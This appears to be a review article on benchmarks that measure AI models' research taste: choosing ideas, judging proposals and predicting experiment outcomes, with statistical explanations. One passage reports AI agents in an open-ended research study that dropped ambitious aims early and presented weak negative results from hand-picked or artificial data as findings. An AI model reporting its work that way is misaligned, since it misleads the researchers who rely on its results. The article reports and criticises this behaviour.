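# Measuring research taste in AI systems: benchmarks of how well models choose ideas and experiments, and the compute-efficiency trend drawn from them

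## What is research taste, and why try to measure it in AI systems?

Research taste is the skill of choosing worthwhile problems and experiments and drawing the right conclusions from the results. Since late 2025, several research groups have built tests that try to measure this skill in AI models, mostly with questions from AI research.

In an afternoon, a team that trains language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can think of a hundred changes to try, such as a different mix of training text or a stricter filter for junk web pages. Testing a change means training a model with it, and the team's computers might handle only five such runs a month. Two teams with the same list, equally good programmers and the same computers can make very different progress in that month, depending on which five ideas they test and how they interpret the results.

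### The parts of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), the most discussed of the new tests, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The team above picked its problem before making the list of a hundred, when someone decided to devote a month of computing to the model's weak arithmetic rather than its slow replies. Designing experiments means choosing the five runs and setting up each one so that its result will be informative. If a single run changes both the training text and the filter, and the model improves, the team won't know which change to keep. Interpreting results includes judging whether a model that scores 1% higher than its predecessor is better or just had a lucky random start. A researcher who can't tell the difference risks basing the next month's work on a chance result.

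*TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic and tactical taste, which it compares to knowing which mountain to climb and knowing how to climb it. Strategic taste covers choosing a problem and noticing when an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste covers designing experiments and analyzing results. Jaffe and Sherburn test only the skill that remains once the problem is fixed. They call this experimental taste, and it corresponds closely to tactical taste. Mahajan and colleagues list how closely strategic and tactical taste are related as an open question. Until it is answered, a high score for designing experiments is weak evidence that a model can also choose good problems.

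Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They reject the view that taste is mere preference, which would have no right answer to test against. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) is more exact, treating taste as judgement whose payoff appears only in later work. For example, tidy code and hasty code may pass the same checks today, but the tidy code is easier to change later.

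A researcher deciding what to do next in a project knows its history so far, h, and has several candidate directions, c₁, c₂ and so on. Following a direction to its end produces an outcome U, such as a final score. Good taste means picking the candidate with the highest expected outcome, E(U | h, c), before trying any of them. A judgement of taste is then a forecast, which can turn out right or wrong. People can still disagree about which outcome to use as U, since the order of ideas may differ depending on whether they are ranked by citations, reduction in error rate or the respect of colleagues.

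### Taste and implementation

The other large part of the work is implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment that someone has already specified. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Taste matters most in the decide, design and analyze phases, while implementation makes up the build and run phases. The two overlap, since the design phase includes engineering specifications and a careful programmer makes small research judgements while working.

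AI systems have moved into research mainly from the implementation side, in the form of agents. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, read what comes back and decide on its next step, over and over, without a person approving each move. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was merging into its codebase by May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The picture for judgement is different. OpenAI reports that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its coding agents produce. (Plans are shorter than programs, so a share of text probably understates how much planning agents do.)

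One experiment shows how much better AI agents can be at one of these skills than the other. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent, with six days, $3,000 worth of model use and further credit for running experiments. The agents completed all of the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

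The agents proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken, so a shortage of ideas does not explain the failure. But they then ruled those directions out using small datasets that were hand-picked or artificial, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The evidence is thin, because the study covered two papers and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have favored their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with a different model and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken, so the study is better evidence that a gap between the two skills exists than of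 how wide it is now.

Most tests of AI research ability would not reveal such a gap. A benchmark scores models on the same fixed tasks by the same rule, so that people can compare them. The usual benchmark for AI research gives an agent a whole job and scores the finished product. If the score is low, the agent may have chosen poor experiments, or it may have chosen good ones and coded them badly. A high score is also ambiguous, because an agent that codes quickly and accurately can try so many things that one of them works. Jaffe and Sherburn criticize end-to-end benchmarks for this ambiguity. They credit their account of research taste to a 2026 position paper by Yilin Huang, whose title states its thesis: AI R&D benchmarks "need to measure research judgment separately."

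Scoring implementation and taste separately is useful for forecasting AI progress. Better implementation mostly saves researchers' working hours, whereas better taste mostly saves computing time. Forecasters who have only a combined score can't tell whether the shortage of researcher time or of computing time is easing.

### Why good choices act like extra hardware

Training a model requires graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic. A small run may take an hour on one chip, and the largest take months on many thousands. Researchers measure this use in GPU hours, where one GPU hour is an hour of work by one GPU. Writing the code faster does not shorten the run. Anthropic says the "doing" part of research takes almost no human time but still uses compute, so the question becomes which experiments are worth running. OpenAI calls compute a limiting factor that may become more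 important as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. But its computing power also grew a great deal over that period, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from faster coding.

Suppose that ten of the team's hundred ideas would help, and that testing each one takes 8 GPU hours. A researcher who picks at random averages one success every ten runs, or 80 GPU hours. A colleague with better judgement, whose picks work one time in five, averages one success every five runs, or 40 GPU hours. The random picker would need two GPUs running experiments in parallel to find successes as quickly as the colleague does with one. Better judgement here has the same effect as doubling the number of GPUs, which is why Mahajan and colleagues describe taste as a multiplier on compute.

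The example simplifies real research in two ways. First, its experiments all take the same amount of compute, whereas a researcher who runs half as many experiments saves nothing if each takes twice as long. Second, the random picker can choose every run without waiting for earlier results. In real research, the third experiment usually depends on the result of the second, so a second GPU is of limited use. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore define experimental taste in terms of serial compute, meaning experiments run one after another on the same hardware. In their sense, a researcher with twice another's taste reaches a given score in half the time on the same machines, but couldn't necessarily match the other's time with half the machines.

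People disagree about how much research taste matters for the pace of AI progress. Mahajan and colleagues quote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, which claims that without better selection of experiments, progress would run into sharply diminishing returns because of limited hardware and waiting time. Anthropic puts less weight on taste. It argues that most AI progress is incremental, made by researchers who scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. On that view, research would speed up considerably even if models never acquired good taste, because people could keep choosing the direction while AI agents did the rest.

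The two positions differ less than they seem to. Anthropic also writes that large-scale research progress depends mostly on how fast, and how many at a time, researchers can run experiments. A shortage of computing power limits both, and the tighter the limit, the more harmful it is to waste a run on the wrong idea. For this reason, several forecasts of AI progress include research taste as an input. Until recently, forecasters could only use expert judgement to set its value.

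### Reading the measurements

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train the model on the training set, compare different versions of it on the validation set to pick the best, and use the test set only once the choice is final. If twenty versions are equally good, one will still score highest on the validation set by chance, and that score will overstate how good it is. The test set played no part in the choice, so the score there is a fairer estimate.

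Even a fair score is an estimate from a limited sample, and a confidence interval shows how far chance alone could have moved it. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Suppose a model picks the better of two research proposals in 60 pairs out of 100. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05, and the 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to each side, from 50% to 70%, so the result is barely distinguishable from tossing a coin. With 1,000 pairs and the same success rate, the interval would shrink to between 57% and 63%. Wide intervals are common in tests of research taste, which tend to be small because making good tasks and hiring experts is expensive.

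Claims about trends often involve exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The doubling time d is how long the quantity takes to double. Starting from N₀, the quantity after a time t is N₀ × 2^(t/d). If a score rises from 0.5 to 2 in eight months, it has doubled twice, so the doubling time is four months. Small differences in d soon lead to large differences in growth. A doubling time of three months, which is about what Jaffe and Sherburn report for experimental taste since December 2025, means 16-fold growth over a year, while a doubling time of four months means 8-fold growth. Over two years, growth would be 256-fold and 64-fold, respectively.

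### Three ways to score a choice

A test of taste needs a standard for which choice was better. The simplest standard is people's opinions. For example, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), of Anthropic, compare models' preferences between AI safety research proposals with those of human researchers. This method works for any written proposal, including one far too expensive to carry out. But experts disagree with one another, and a model can match their verdicts by sharing their blind spots.

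Anthropic also tested models on 129 moments from real work sessions at which a researcher had taken a detour. The models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, so the figures do not show that models make better choices than researchers in general. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the comparison rests on the judge's informed opinion of how they would have turned out.

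Other tests score models against what later happened in the field. Mahajan and colleagues test whether a model can tell which papers went on to collect citations fastest. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses conference awards, researchers' later publications and new records on benchmark leaderboards, and prevents the model from looking up any of these outcomes. Such records are plentiful, and experts don't have to grade the answers. But a paper can attract citations because its authors are famous or had a lot of computing power, as Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge of their measure. Published papers also mostly report experiments that worked, so a test built on them is a poor measure of whether a model can recognize an idea that will fail.

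The most direct way to judge a choice of experiment is by the result of running it. In *TasteVal*, the model under test proposes experiments, a fixed AI agent carries them out, and the score of the final product measures how good the choices were. *The Tasteful Agent* instead finds points in records of agents' earlier work where the work could have gone either of two ways, and counts how often a model picks the branch that ended with the better result. Neither fame nor fashion can affect these scores. However, both methods require that every choice take few enough resources to try, and that success be measurable as a number within hours or days. Those conditions suit the design of experiments much better than the choice of problems, where the answer may take years and researchers may still disagree about it.

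## How well do models judge research proposals?

Carrying out a research proposal can take months and more computing power than a test's designers have. Six benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 instead score models against the citations that papers later received, the preferences of experienced researchers, or the work later published in a field. Models get more than 80% of the answers right on one benchmark and do no better than chance on others. Scores seem to depend more on how a benchmark defines a correct answer than on which model is tested.

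### Predicting citations

Mahajan and colleagues built *TastyBench* in December 2025 around citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations. If C is a paper's total number of citations t months after publication, its velocity is dC/dt, the slope of C against t. They counted citations in fixed windows of time and fitted a straight line to the totals. The usual formula for the slope of such a line is

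V = Σ(t − t̄)(C − C̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ and C̄ are the averages of the times and the totals. Suppose a paper has 6, 15, 21, 33 and 45 citations after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 months. The average time is 9 months and the average total is 24, so the upper sum is 288, the lower sum is 90, and the velocity is 3.2 citations a month.

Mahajan and colleagues started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning for language models (training by reward rather than by example), all from the first three months of 2024 and with at least 20 citations. They kept the 38 that proposed new algorithms for improving models' mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked these by velocity over their first 15 months. A language model reduced each abstract to its core idea and left out the results. A judge model then compared the ideas two at a time, and the Elo method, which is used to rate chess players, converted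 its choices into a ranking. The judge's score was the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by velocity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and some weaker models did about equally badly. They did no better or worse when asked which project to pursue, which would gain citations fastest, or which had done so. Longer summaries, available for 25 of the papers, barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss how the work turned out. Mahajan and colleagues conclude only that the models lacked superhuman taste, and they report no human score that would support a stronger claim.

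With 38 papers, 95% of random rankings would produce a correlation between about −0.32 and 0.32, so a model with slight skill could easily look like one with none. Every paper in the sample had also already collected at least 20 citations, so the models had to distinguish successful papers from more successful ones rather than from failures.

Models do far better when the options differ more. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* takes 2.1 million papers and pairs those from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. A model reads both titles and abstracts and picks the more cited paper. It answers twice, with the order swapped, and gets credit only if both answers are right, so random guessing would score 25%. On 1,000 such pairs, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6%. The researchers also trained a much smaller open model, Qwen3-30B, by rewarding it for correct picks,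 which raised its score from 69.7% to 82.7%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were published after the period the training data covers.

The model might simply learn which authors are famous. The researchers checked this with 541 pairs in which both papers had links to the same faculty member, and training still improved accuracy by at least eight percentage points. A larger problem is that abstracts usually report results. A model may read, for example, that a method halved the cost of training, which nobody choosing between proposals would know. When *TastyBench* removed the results, the models' apparent skill disappeared, although its narrower range of papers may explain as much of the difference as the missing results do.

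*Proof of Time* contains more than 30,000 questions about the future of research. In a typical question, the model sees four papers from the same conference and year and picks the one that will be cited most. Other questions cover the award tier a paper reached, which anonymous paper a given professor wrote, or the range a model's benchmark score will fall into. The researchers tested the models with and without tools for searching and analyzing a frozen collection of earlier records. The tools helped a great deal on tasks that required combining evidence from many records, but little or inconsistently on others.

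The benchmark's creators call it "semi-verifiable" because anyone can check the outcomes, but they are imperfect signs of a good idea. Some outcomes have little to do with taste. Recognizing a professor's next paper requires knowing that person's habits, and the professor may have poor judgement. The citation questions also favor papers that drew attention early, since the papers date from 2025 and the benchmark appeared in January 2026.

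### Agreeing with experienced researchers

Experts can compare two projects that nobody has carried out. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton use such comparisons to test how well models judge AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have inspired these proposals, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the new proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them worked on each question, first alone and then in pairs, where they discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

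Baig and colleagues tested whether the scores reflected any shared judgement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the held-out researchers, the two who had scored the same proposals but belonged to the other discussion pair. The table shows how often they agreed; chance agreement is 50%.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
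| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All levels | 53% | 49% |

The rise from 53% to 68% therefore comes from both keeping only the preferences that researchers felt strongly confident about and using the scores from after the discussion. When preferences at all confidence levels are counted, agreement fell slightly after discussion. Among strongly confident preferences, it rose by nine points, but each stage had only 60 to 80 comparisons, so the rise could be due to chance. If the gain is real, it came from the conversation itself, because averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave only 57% agreement.

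The recorded discussions suggest why talking might help. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a partner can quickly point out. In 23%, the researchers disagreed on factual predictions, such as how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease of completion.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They capped each proposal at ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal its researcher preferred, and one person supplied 38 of the 92 answers.

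The human score of 77% is an estimate, since no group of experts took the finished test. For each proposal in a pair, Baig and colleagues drew a score at random from one of the held-out researchers, often a different person for each proposal, and checked whether the two scores put the proposals in the same order as the answer key. The order matched 77% of the time on 85 pairs, with ties removed. Different people use a five-point scale differently, which probably pushes the estimate down. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where one held-out researcher had scored both proposals. But the 77% estimate falls to about 70% when the four proposals that appear most often are removed, leaving 52 pairs.

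Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on 92 pairs of proposals, and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 0.051, which gives a 95% interval from 50% to 70%. This interval is too narrow, because many pairs share a proposal and so are not independent.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19, so luck probably raised its score. If 19 models had guessed independently, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the highest score would have been about 60% on average. The actual scores ranged from 41% to 60%, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, scored 56%, while the much newer and stronger Opus 5 scored 51%. The test therefore cannot rank these models. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort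 on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was not merely lucky, but both figures come from the same 92 pairs.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is less likely to be due to chance, since it is about two and a half standard errors. But on the 52 pairs without the most frequent proposals, the gap shrinks to eight points (62% against 70%), which chance could easily produce.

Some of the models' errors seem to come from misunderstanding the task rather than from poor taste. When Fable 5 could see the questions that had inspired the proposals, it agreed with the researcher on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but on only 31% of the pairs whose proposals answered the same question. The models' written explanations suggest that in same-question pairs they often judged how well each proposal answered the question, although they had been instructed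 to judge its quality as research. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points. There were only 18 such pairs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

One reader objected to Baig and colleagues' comparison of people and models because the researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, while each model answered alone. The reader added that the researchers agreed with each other clearly more often than chance only after discussion. Baig and colleagues accepted both points but argued that a model built to reason at length should make better use of extra thinking time on its own than when prompted to imitate a discussion. They also conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

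The argument about thinking time is only partly convincing, because Fable 5 was the only model whose accuracy improved with more reasoning in both test formats. Baig and colleagues did not test whether a debate between models would help the other models. The researchers also had little time. Another reader calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, so 77% is probably not the best that careful experts could achieve.

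### Anticipating what a field will publish

A third standard uses researchers' actions rather than their opinions, because spending months on an idea shows more commitment to it than rating it highly. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write 200 research ideas on ten AI topics. For half of the ideas, the model could search papers from before June 2023, and for the other half it received only the name of the topic. Jiang then looked for similar work among 27,589 papers from the following 30 months, using a program that measures how close two texts are in meaning. Each paper has a value of 0.6c + 0.4v, where c is its citation count scaled from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if it appeared at a leading conference and 0 if not. An idea's score is the highest value among the papers it matches, or zero if it matches none.

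Ideas written with access to the literature averaged 0.297, compared with 0.119 for ideas written without it. A second model, Qwen3-32B, graded the same ideas from 1 to 10 and gave the two groups almost identical averages, 7.44 and 7.40. Jiang concludes that model judges overlook a large difference in quality and favor ideas that sound original.

The 2.5-fold gap is weaker evidence than it looks. Citation counts are very uneven, so scaling them against the most cited paper in the pool leaves most papers with a c close to zero. The median score of the literature-assisted ideas was 0.403, which is about what an idea gets for resembling any ordinary paper at a leading conference. Llama's training data also ran to December 2023, six months past the cutoff. One of the successes that Jiang highlights matched IP-Adapter, a method for controlling image generators that came out in August 2023, so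 the model may have reproduced it from its training data rather than predicted it. The same model wrote both sets of ideas, so such leaks do not by themselves explain the gap.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare whole research communities instead of single ideas. They had agents search the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals. They then compared these with 11,566 papers from the same areas that appeared between January and August 2026.

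The citation score measures whether agents build on the same earlier work as people do. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of sources they share divided by the number of different sources they cite in total. If each cites 20 sources and they have 8 in common, the overlap is 8/32, or 0.25. Each proposal's score is its highest overlap with any paper, and each paper's score is its highest overlap with any proposal. The final score is the harmonic mean of the average proposal score and the average paper score, which is low if either average is low. Agents therefore can't do well by writing the same proposal 300 times, even if its sources closely match a paper's.

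The idea score compares the content of papers and proposals. A language model summarizes each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model then compares each 2026 paper with the five most similar proposals and records the headings under which at least one proposal matches the paper. Rarer matches count for more. Each heading has weight −log₂ p, where p is the fraction of human papers that match another human paper under that heading. In research on machine-learning systems, 28% of papers match another paper on problem but only 4% on approach, so a matching approach counts about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

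The agents reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is the score that the 2026 papers get when compared with one another, which averages about 19% for citations and 12% for ideas, so the agents' actual score on ideas was about 2%. The comparison favors people, who could read each other's new work during 2026, while the agents' library stopped at 2025. Zhong and colleagues accept this and treat the human level as a reference line. The smaller number of proposals, usually 300 per group, explains little of the gap, because groups up to 17 times larger still fell far short.

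Agents agreed with people about problems much more often than about solutions. For example, some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few at a time, so a computer loses time loading the ones it needs. One human paper retrained the part that selects experts so that it chose experts already loaded more often. An agent working on the same problem proposed predicting which experts would be needed and loading them early. The score counts the agent's approach as a miss, even if it would have worked better.

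Matching the community's choices therefore doesn't by itself show good taste. Zhong and colleagues use "taste" descriptively, to mean the choices a community makes, and they count a weak paper as much as a strong one. To check quality, they asked 11 reviewers to grade 96 proposals and 96 of the human papers without knowing which were which. The proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers averaged 71. Proposals that matched no paper averaged 47, compared with 54 for those that matched one, which suggests that the agents' unusual ideas were mostly not good ones that researchers had overlooked.

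The gap between proposals and papers is hard to interpret because the reviewers read abstracts, and only a finished paper's abstract can report that the method succeeded. The reviewers also labeled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, so they often knew what they were grading. The comparison between matched and unmatched proposals avoids most of these problems, but it uses only 48 of each.

The differences between models suggest that the idea score is not a good measure of taste. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, had the highest idea score, but the reviewers gave its proposals the lowest overall rating, 23. They rated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals highest, at 47, close to the human papers' 49, although its idea score was among the lowest. Llama's idea score may have been high because its proposals were vaguer, since a broad motivation such as making models cheaper to run fits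 many papers. Most of the six models were small or inexpensive, so the results may understate what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

### Where the standards disagree

The choice of standard would matter less if different standards usually favored the same ideas, and sometimes they do. The model that *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained on citations also picked the paper with the better peer-review scores in 88.5% of 611 pairs from a machine-learning conference. But those were finished papers, and people may well both praise and cite a paper because its results are strong.

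For ideas that nobody has tried, researchers' preferences and similarity to later papers can favor opposite kinds of proposals. Baig and colleagues had five models say which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was easier to complete. Researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models considered more novel, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.51, and those that the models considered harder. Jiang found the reverse among ideas written with access to the literature. Ideas that a model considered novel scored lower, with a correlation of −0.29, and those it considered feasible scored higher. The two studies used different judges and topics, so they are not a controlled comparison. Part of Jiang's result also follows from the method, because an unusual idea has few similar papers to match. Still, training a model to please researchers might lead to bolder proposals, while training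 it to match later papers might lead to safer ones, and in either case the developer could report that the model's taste had improved.

Citations have a different bias, towards fashionable topics. A paper on a growing topic has more potential readers to cite it, so a model can score well by knowing which topics are growing. That forecasting skill is useful to a researcher who wants attention, but it does not show which experiment will work. Expert preferences are less tied to popularity, but a model loses a point if it notices a flaw the experts overlooked. The low agreement in *TASTE* suggests that experts overlook or dispute a great deal.

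Scoring proposals by how closely they match later publications rewards conformity, a particular drawback when the goal is to use AI to speed up research. A proposal that closely resembles a paper due out in three months gets a high score, but carrying it out would add little to what the field was about to learn. The most valuable proposal may be a good one that nobody else would have pursued, and it would score zero. Telling it apart from a merely strange one requires better judges or the result of the experiment.

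## Can models predict how an experiment will turn out?

An experiment can settle questions that reviewers cannot, but it uses computing time. A researcher who can predict the result doesn't need to run the experiment, which is why Jaffe and Sherburn list prediction as one of the abilities behind experimental taste. Unreliable predictions are less useful because they lead researchers to skip some experiments that would have worked, and those mistakes go unnoticed.

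Predictions are also easier to score than most judgements of taste, because they can be checked against the experiment's result. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models usually predicted results better than chance, but they had more trouble beating simple rules, such as assuming that the next score will equal the last one.

### Picking the better of two ideas

The earliest large test dates from June 2025, and newer models have since overtaken all the models it covered. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of methods compared in the same conference paper, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. A model read descriptions of both methods, without their results, and predicted which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. The test set had 1,585 pairs, each with at least one method from after June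 2024, the training cutoff of the main model, GPT-4.1.

GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even when it could search earlier papers. After further training on 6,000 older pairs, it scored 77%. Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs from their own areas of language research. Five researchers voted on each pair, and the majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, compared with 64.4% for the trained system.

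The system answered only seven more pairs correctly than the researchers did, 29 against 22, and the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each pair. The result is good evidence that the task is hard for people working quickly, but weaker evidence that the system has better judgement than experts.

Papers usually report that their own new method performed best, so a model could do well just by spotting the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy depended little on which idea was newer. They also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. There were so few pairs because researchers had spent about 100 hours implementing each idea. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%, with an interval from 47% to 80%, so this test can't rule out guessing.

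In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. Training raised its score from 20.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5, without special training, scored 61.1%.

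A model can score below 50% because, as in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, it gets credit only if it picks the better idea in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that always picks the first idea scores zero, because its choice changes when the order is swapped. Qwen3-8B's low score therefore reflects inconsistency more than bad judgement of research, and part of its improvement came from learning to ignore the order. After training, it gave consistent answers on more than 85% of pairs.

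Wen and colleagues used the same rule, which put their system at a disadvantage against the researchers, who answered each pair only once.

Mule and colleagues' main test is undemanding, because the training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and years. On 705 newer pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, the trained model scored 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. A version trained to write out its reasoning first scored 49.1%. It also scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' test pairs, the best result of any version. However, its explanations were often superficial. It sometimes justified a choice by calling the idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

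### Predicting the size of an effect

A researcher deciding whether a gain is worth a week of computing needs to know how large it would be, which a choice between two ideas doesn't show. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict scores. Three models first proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. Half the prompts asked for an improvement, and half asked for a plausible change that would make the solution worse. Five models then received the current code, its score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score. After excluding failed runs and unusable predictions, Bansal and colleagues analyzed 269 changes.

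Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for. R² ranged from 0.13 for the open model Kimi K3 to 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5. Under simple statistical assumptions, a model's top-ranked idea achieves on average √R² of the gain from the best idea available, which for Opus 5.5 is √0.49, or 70%. Opus 5.5 also correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes. Always predicting a fall would have been right slightly more than half the time.

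Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When the real change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should show this pattern, because the best forecast lies closer to the average than the outcome does. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's slope would equal its R², and Opus 5.5's slope is higher than its R² of 0.49. Dividing R² by the slope shows that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of one standard deviation, the real change averaged about 0.8. A researcher using these forecasts should therefore shrink them a little rather than enlarge them.

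Accuracy varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. On the dog task, it expected a stronger penalty on large weights in the initial classifier to hurt the score badly, but the change improved the score by one standard deviation. Each experiment ran only once, so some of the apparent errors may be noise. The runs were also small, with a limit of 15 minutes. The competitions are old and public, so a model may remember what worked in them.

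Researchers who have spent months on a project also know how earlier changes to the same system turned out. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues tested how much this knowledge helps with prediction. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research environments, each with its own model, training method and measure of success. The experiments had used about 172,000 GPU hours. Claude Opus 5 then predicted the gain from changes it had not seen, both with and without past results in its prompt.

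When Opus 5 could read past results from the same environment, the average rank correlation between its predicted gains and the actual gains rose from 0.506 to 0.774 across five environments. Results from other environments helped less, raising the correlation from 0.628 to 0.729 on a different set of tests. In one environment, going from low to maximum reasoning effort raised the correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, whereas adding past results at low effort raised it to 0.892. In a comparison of 13 models, the worst model with past results ranked changes better than the best model without them.

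Better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus 5 picked three experiments out of 16, the gain it lost by missing the best candidate was 58% smaller on average if it had past results from the same environment. In a longer trial with 24 experiments, the best improvement found was 15.8% larger with past results than without them. A test without past results, like that of Bansal and colleagues, therefore probably understates how well a model could predict late in a long project.

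Researchers can also forecast a run's outcome after it has started and stop the run if it looks unpromising. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 20% of 682 real training runs, along with the settings, a description and parts of the code, and asked them to predict the rest. The skill score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's error to the error from repeating the last observed value, so a score of 0.66 means the forecast's error is about a third as large.

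GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 on loss curves, which track a model's error during training and are usually smooth. A curve-fitting program that used only the numbers scored 0.62, so the language model's wider knowledge added little. That knowledge helped much more on the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, although stopping those runs early would save a lot of computing time.

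Zhao and colleagues also trained a set of runs in which a change to the code took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves showed no trace of it. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which run would end up ahead in all 36 pairs, while picking the current leader was right 46% of the time. This is clear evidence that the models' predictions draw on some knowledge of how training works, though all the pairs came from a single set of related runs.

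### Forecasting experiments of one's own

Choosing what to test is a larger part of research taste than forecasting the results of experiments someone else chose. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models the text and code of seven recent papers on language processing as starting points, or seed papers. Each model worked on each paper once as a single agent and once as a team of copies, proposing five small experiments each time. One attempt failed, leaving 415 experiments.

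For each of the five experiments, the agent wrote down a hypothesis, a method and a threshold the result had to pass. Once these were final, it estimated the probability that each result would pass and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Another agent then tried to run all five, with up to 45 minutes on a single GPU for each. Attempting even the lowest-ranked experiments makes it possible to check the first agent's ranking. Three models audited the results for soundness and research value, and two models searched the literature for earlier work.

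The auditors and literature searches found 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the seed paper in a non-obvious way. Most of the others checked the paper's claims or extended it in ways many researchers would.

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the result passed, 0 if it failed). An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the result passes and 0.64 if it fails, so lower is better. The agents averaged 0.192. Using the pass rate from the other six papers as the forecast for each experiment would have scored 0.240.

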